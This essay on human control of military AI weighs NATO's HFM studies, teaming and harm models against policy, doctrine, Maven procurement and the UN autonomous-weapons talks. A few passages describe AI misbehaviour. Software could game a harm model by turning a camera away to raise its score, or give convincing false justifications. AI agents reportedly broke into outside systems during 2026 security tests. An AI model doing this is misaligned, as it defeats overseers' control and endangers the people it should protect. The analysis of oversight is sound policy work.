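Tsamados and colleagues would replace supervision with teaming for systems based on foundation models. These systems process information too quickly for a supervisor to follow and can't reliably detect when a task is beyond their abilities. They may also respond differently to the same request, so the operator doesn't know what abnormal behaviour looks like. The researchers call ordinary supervision *negative control*, because the person only corrects the system when something goes wrong. In *positive control*, the person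 helps shape the system's work throughout.

Tsamados and colleagues propose that people and AI need a shared understanding of the task and of each other's abilities, good communication, reliable commitments, and conventions that develop with practice. This fits the finding that dividing the work helps, and regular involvement might also slow skill loss. But they acknowledge that research on teaming has focused more on performance than on control. They cite a review of 76 studies, most of which took place in laboratories and used simulations or games. An officer busy working with the software may also find it harder to notice when both are wrong. Teaming could improve much of the work, but someone outside the team should still be able to stop it.

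Another approach is to build human values into the machine's goals. *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI* (Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven, 2023), a TNO paper, proposes that a group including lawyers, ethicists, soldiers, engineers and non-governmental organisations first agree on a mission's goals and values. Engineers can then turn these into a *harm model*, an approximate representation that guides the system. Simple rules may be enough for Goalkeeper, the Dutch navy's automatic anti-missile gun. For complex and urgent situations, the paper suggests a mathematical model and a "human-before-the-loop", whose decisions the system carries out later.

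The paper's example is a UN compound under attack by dozens of small drones while refugees are walking towards it. The commander avoids shooting down drones above the refugees. When she loses the video that shows where the refugees are, she switches the defence to automatic. The automatic system is less accurate than a skilled operator, but it still receives data from the observation drone, and its designers have programmed it not to attack drones above people. Her choice is sensible because the system now has better information than she does.

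Refugees then report that insurgents are gathering rocket artillery in the village. If the harm model doesn't cover this threat, the operator has to take over. The method therefore still needs someone who notices what the model has left out and has kept the skill to act. More capable software might also be better at exploiting gaps in the model. If the model counts harm only to people the camera can see, the software could improve its score by pointing the camera elsewhere, without protecting anyone. Elands and colleagues recognise that these models are approximations and say that the method still needs a lot of research. No established body exists to decide whether the group that chooses the values represents everyone it should.

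The remaining proposal is to rule out AI where people can't have enough control. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* suggests barring autonomy in some contexts, such as when armed robots operate in cities. Tsamados and colleagues also accept that some tasks may tolerate too little risk for AI to be used, even with human control.

Refusing to use a machine can lead to more deaths if it really does distinguish civilians from fighters better than soldiers do. But whoever wants to use it should have to demonstrate this in conditions similar to those of its intended use, because a high score on another task isn't enough. Refusal makes most sense when a mistake would be irreversible and the force has time to do something else. It makes much less sense for point defence against missiles over empty sea.

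### Accuracy and authority

The override formula only measures whether the software labels boats correctly, so a very accurate system may still pursue the wrong aim or exceed its orders or permissions. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Greater competence can make such behaviour more dangerous, because a weaker agent would be more likely to fail.

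An officer should therefore be cautious about reversing the software's label for a boat, but not about enforcing the captain's limits. If the gun turns towards a closed stretch of sea, the officer should stop it even if the boat there is hostile. The officer doesn't need to recognise boats better than the software does, just as a commander doesn't need to be the best shot in the unit to order a ceasefire. A mechanical stop that prevents the gun from pointing at the harbour would enforce one of these limits however capable the software became.

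Wrong aims are harder to detect, because a system can obey every limit and still pursue a badly chosen goal. For example, it might always rank boats by how easy they are to hit and leave the most dangerous one until last. An officer may not notice this during one watch, so someone has to compare the system's choices over many watches with what the captain wanted. They should use camera footage and independent logs, because the software may produce very convincing justifications for its choices.

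## Have the studies changed NATO doctrine or national policy?

A navy will check whether a gun's automated decisions match the captain's intentions only if someone is required to do so. Armed forces set such requirements through policy, doctrine and contracts, so the NATO studies can affect practice at sea only if their ideas are included in one of these.

### What would count as influence?

A *citation* is the weakest evidence of influence, since an official can cite HFM-330 and then ignore it. *Shared wording* is a little stronger, although both texts may have borrowed from a third. A *requirement* in doctrine or a purchase contract is much stronger, because an officer or manufacturer must comply with it. The strongest evidence would be *a test that can block a system's deployment*, such as a rule that a navy can't send a gun to sea until enough officers have caught planted mistakes in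 a simulator.

Even a strict rule may not have been influenced by the NATO groups. The American requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" dates from 2012, when the HFM Panel was still studying how one person could supervise several drones. When a rule was adopted therefore matters as much as how strict it is in judging whether the studies influenced it. NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption* (2026) gives most of the policy dates below.

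| Date | NATO studies | NATO policy and purchases |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | Berlin workshop (HFM-322) | First AI strategy |
| November 2021 | | New edition of the targeting doctrine |
| October 2022 | | Autonomy plan and review board |
| July 2024 | | Revised AI strategy |
| October 2024 | Amsterdam symposium (HFM-377) | |
| March 2025 | | Contract for the Maven Smart System |
| June 2025 | | Plan to adopt new technology within 24 months |
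| December 2025 | HFM-330 report | |
| July 2026 | | Ankara summit decisions on drones and production |

Of these decisions, only Ankara's came after the HFM-330 report. The earlier ones could still reflect the groups' interim work, or advice from members whose institutes also worked for ministries.

### The six principles

NATO's defence ministers endorsed the alliance's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021, four days before the Berlin workshop opened. In the published summary, the allies commit to six principles for any military AI they develop or consider deploying: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation.

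Two of these principles directly concern human control. Under responsibility and accountability, people must develop and use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and "clear human responsibility shall apply". Governability calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction". People must also be able to detect and prevent unintended effects, and to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

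The summary doesn't use the phrase "meaningful human control." The warship's gun could satisfy the governability principle by having a working stop button, even if the officer had only two seconds to press it. "Appropriate" is as vague as the word "sufficient" in HFM-330's draft requirements, but those drafts at least list what a person has to know and do.

Most of this wording seems to come from the US Department of Defense, which adopted five principles for AI in February 2020. They included "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. The American text didn't mention human-machine interaction, but the UN's 2019 guiding principles on autonomous weapons did. The allies could therefore have written both principles without reading anything by the HFM groups.

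NATO leaders endorsed a revised AI strategy in Washington in July 2024, and this appears to be the current version. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) reported that it made generative AI a top priority and that the alliance had released only a summary. The six principles stayed the same. The summary lists "accountability in human-machine teaming" among the issues that deserve attention, which is closer to the language of the HFM studies, but it still does not mention "meaningful human control".

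The most promising part of the revision is its call for allied testing facilities that can determine whether an AI application is safe to use and complies with the principles, under various "technological, procedural and operational conditions". This wording would allow the facilities to test an officer together with the software, but the summary doesn't require this or give the facilities any authority to stop a system.

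### The review board and the autonomy plan

In October 2022 the defence ministers agreed to set up a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to turn the six principles into practical tools. Each nation nominates one member, who may come from government, a university, a company or civil society.

The board began work on a certification standard in February 2023 and aimed to finish it that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). NATO doesn't appear to have announced that the standard is complete. In July 2026, NATO still described the board as the focal point of its efforts to govern AI responsibly.

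A finished standard would have limited reach. In its summary of the board's role, NATO describes a "process standard", which concerns how a team develops a system more than how well the system works. Project owners periodically assess themselves against the principles. NATO's own bodies will have to comply with the standard once it exists, but national armed forces, which own nearly all the alliance's weapons, may choose whether to use it.

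The board also has instructions to avoid "unnecessary barriers" to adopting AI quickly. This aim is reasonable, since slow approval can leave soldiers with worse equipment, but it gives the board a reason to prefer questions that are easy to answer. If the board asks whether users can reject a targeting tool's recommendations, the tool's owner will say yes if the screen has a "reject" button. The board could instead ask how many planted mistakes trained users rejected, and how long they had to decide. Adding that question to the self-assessment would take little effort and would bring it much closer to a test of control.

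When the ministers approved the board, they also endorsed an Autonomy Implementation Plan. According to NATO's summary, the plan applies the six principles to autonomous systems that use AI and aligns NATO with the UN's 2019 guiding principles. The summary contains no wording on human control.

One of the plan's goals is for allies to manage "different levels of autonomy" when they use their systems together, although the HFM-247 group had already moved on from fixed levels before the plan came out. The plan also aims for "appropriate levels of trust", which fits the research on trust calibration, but trust is such a common theme in writing about AI that the phrase is weak evidence of where the idea came from.

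### Doctrine on targeting and command

Doctrine is closer to an officer's daily work than strategy is. NATO sets it out in allied joint publications, which member nations ratify, sometimes with reservations. NATO published a new edition of the one on targeting, AJP-3.9, in November 2021, too soon after the Berlin workshop to incorporate its results.

AJP-3.9 describes a six-phase targeting cycle that starts with the commander's objectives and ends with an assessment of the attack. In between, staff develop targets, choose suitable weapons and plan the mission, and a commander decides what to attack. The procedure is authoritative and gives people a great deal of control before an attack. But NATO based it on experience of earlier campaigns and the law of armed conflict, long before the HFM groups began to study AI.

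The HFM work could add requirements within those phases. In the Berlin intelligence scenario, the targeting cell never saw the recogniser's confidence value, so the staff could follow every phase of the cycle correctly and still not make an informed choice. Doctrine could require software to pass on its confidence and the source of each report, or forbid staff to propose a target without that information.

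In NATO's agreed terminology, *control* is a commander's authority over part of the activities of subordinate organisations, while HFM-330 uses the word for influence over the AI-based system itself. An officer can have full control of a drone squadron in the doctrinal sense even if nobody can influence its drones once they have taken off. Adding "meaningful human control" to command doctrine without explaining this difference would confuse many readers.

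New terms can also take a long time to settle. Kunertova notes that NATO's official definitions of artificial intelligence date from 1995 and 2005.

### Britain, the Netherlands and a centre of excellence

The link between research and policy is most direct in Britain, because Boardman and Butcher worked for the Ministry of Defence's own laboratory. They presented their account of human control to a NATO audience in 2019. The ministry's 2022 AI policy committed it to "context-appropriate human involvement", and in November 2024 it issued JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers for responsible AI.

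The dates make it plausible that British scientists influenced British policy. They are weaker evidence that NATO did, because the same scientists could have advised their ministry without joining a NATO group. Some of the wording in NATO research seems to have come from British policy. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, from the 2024 symposium, has almost the same phrase in its title as the policy of two years earlier.

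In the Netherlands, the policy came before the research. Two government advisory bodies recommended meaningful human control over autonomous weapons in 2015, and the government accepted the principle the following year. The exploratory team in which TNO took part was active in 2019. The Dutch defence ministry pays for much of TNO's military research, so the policy probably helped create demand for the methods that van Diggelen and his colleagues then developed. If Dutch officials now use those methods to write requirements, the research has usefully influenced how the Netherlands applies the principle, but not the decision to adopt it.

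NATO C2COE's *Towards Improved Pathways for Human–Machine Teaming in Command and Control* (2026), dated 21 January, came out within days of the HFM-330 announcement. It reports on a workshop about teaming in headquarters that direct operations across several domains. It treats teaming as a "socio-technical capability" and stresses culture, knowledge of the system, trust and training. HFM-330 reached a similar view of control.

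The task group's report had been public for only a week, so it can hardly have influenced a workshop that was already over. Earlier HFM work may have influenced it, or both groups may have drawn on the same research. The centre's paper is also advisory. NATO accredits its centres of excellence, but nations fund them and they are outside the alliance's command structure.

### The UN talks

The idea that people exercise control throughout a weapon's life was already part of the UN talks in Geneva before Britain submitted its "sunrise" diagram there in 2020. In 2018 the UN's expert group listed points of contact between people and machines, from research to the review after use. Britain's diagram presented the idea in a convenient form, which NATO researchers later used in their own work.

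In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked the expert group to draft elements of an "instrument", without deciding whether it would be a treaty. Over the next three years the group met formally for 30 days and worked on a *rolling text*, a draft that its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised as the talks went on.

A November 2024 version of the rolling text from the CCW Group of Governmental Experts would have prohibited the use of autonomous weapons without "context-appropriate human control and judgement", according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The British policy of 2022 also uses "context-appropriate", which suggests British influence but doesn't prove it. The term was still in the December 2025 draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025).

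*CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, from Reaching Critical Will, explains that the chair then moved human judgement and control from the part on existing law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. This would have mattered a great deal in a treaty, because a state could violate a separate obligation on control even when an attack hits only lawful targets.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on the night of 4–5 September 2026. In den Bosch described the report the following week, in a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed elements require control and human judgement so that forces comply with the law of armed conflict, and specify how people exercise them. They also list ways to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life. Those measures rest on a requirement that people can understand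 how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. This requirement is close to "ability to predict", one of the NATO exploratory team's six dimensions.

Other parts disappeared in the last days. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that references to design and development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were cut. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. Austria complained at the following week's meeting about fundamental last-minute changes, and the document list kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, does include a revised draft dated 3 September.

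HFM-330's lifecycle approach relies on much of this deleted material. NATO's members, including the United States, had also endorsed reliability, explainability and traceability in the alliance's AI strategy. Governments may accept a word as a principle for their own forces but resist it in a text that could become a treaty. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* notes that the United States sought flexibility on human judgement even though the text was non-binding.

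Turkey, another NATO member, said in a statement transcribed by the United Nations that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct control of a weapon. The NATO researchers would agree about constant control, but they expect more control beforehand in its place. Turkey's statement leaves existing law to determine how much prior control a state must exercise.

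The convention's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to develop an instrument over two years. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the states agreed on "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate". By September, 70 of the convention's 128 member states had supported negotiations on binding rules, but the convention makes decisions by consensus.

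The talks have therefore produced shared wording but no binding requirement. The NATO research may still prove useful to them, because the experts have until late 2028 to work out what "control and human judgement" should mean in an instrument. Britain has already asked for legal, military and technical expertise in that work.

### What has NATO bought?

In March 2025 NATO's communications agency bought the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir. The software combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff at NATO's operational command with targeting and planning, so it performs many of the same functions as the fusion systems in the Berlin scenario. NATO's military headquarters said the purchase took only six months from setting out the requirement to acquiring the system, one of the fastest in the alliance's history. HFM-330, by comparison, worked for about four years.

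NATO doesn't appear to have published any requirement for human control in the Maven contract. The contract may contain one, since many terms of military software contracts are confidential. Staff who use Maven also still have to follow targeting doctrine. But outsiders can't find out whether a targeting cell sees the software's confidence values, or whether anyone tested how often officers catch its mistakes.

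The pressure to buy quickly has grown since. At the 2025 summit in The Hague, NATO leaders endorsed a plan to adopt new technology within 24 months at most, which is meant to help allies speed up procurement and accept risk. In Ankara a year later, they announced "NATO's Drone Edge", with more than $40 billion for defences against drones over five years. They also want five times as many drone operators by the end of 2027. If they succeed, at least four in five operators will be new, and few of them will have seen the software fail unless their training includes such failures.

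The Ankara programme includes a marketplace for counter-drone systems that are "NATO-tested" and compatible with each other. A manufacturer whose system fails the tests presumably can't sell it there, so the testing could become a way to block systems. NATO's description of the marketplace doesn't mention human control. Testers could add it fairly easily by measuring, for example, whether an operator can prevent a system from firing at a friendly drone. This would matter most over towns, where a medical service or a television crew may also be flying drones. Over open sea, good limits on the system might be enough.

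UNIAN's *В НАТО нашли способ остановить Россию еще до начала наступления*, a Ukrainian report based on Business Insider, describes a larger plan for a network of sensors, drones and satellites along NATO's eastern border. The network would probably use software from Palantir and others, and armed uncrewed systems would form the first line of defence. If one part failed, others would take over. That would make the network harder to destroy, but it might also make it harder for an officer to know which system is acting and how to stop it.

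RMF24's *NATO opracowało „Teorię zwycięstwa” na wypadek ataku Rosji. Bloomberg ujawnia szczegóły*, a Polish summary of a Bloomberg report, also says the alliance's new military strategy relies on self-steering drones and AI targeting. The strategy is not public, so it may contain limits that the press hasn't reported.

In November 2026 the head of the agency that bought Maven announced €2.7 billion of business opportunities over two years, including AI and command systems (Soha, *NATO cảnh báo phải sẵn sàng cho xung đột*, 2026). The agency could include a requirement for human control in each of those contracts.

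### Slow influence, or very little?

On a hopeful view, the studies are groundwork for standards that don't exist yet. The HFM groups can offer draft requirements and a list of methods to NATO's review board, which needs practical tools, and to the UN experts, who need to explain what control involves. Many of the researchers work for institutes that already advise the ministries concerned. A British or Dutch official who has to write a requirement next year can call someone who spent four years on the question, and the research may shape that requirement without being cited.

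It is also far too early to expect the final report to have changed doctrine. The report came out less than a year ago, and nations have to agree on each new edition of NATO doctrine.

A more critical view is that buyers have not needed the research. NATO took its principles mostly from American and UN texts, left its review board without power over national forces, and bought a targeting system without publishing how its users would stay in control. The HFM-330 report came late, but that explains only part of this, because the exploratory team had its six dimensions in 2019 and a contract written in 2025 could have used them.

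The evidence so far better supports the less favorable view of the studies' influence. The studies share ideas and some wording with official documents, and people connect them to British and Dutch policy, but no published NATO requirement or test clearly comes from them. The more hopeful view is mainly a prediction about the next few years. A contract that defined HFM-330's "sufficient time" in seconds would be one sign that it is coming true. NATO may have good reasons to keep that number secret, because an attacker could use it to overload the crew, but it could still publish who tests whether a system meets the requirement and whether that person can stop the purchase.
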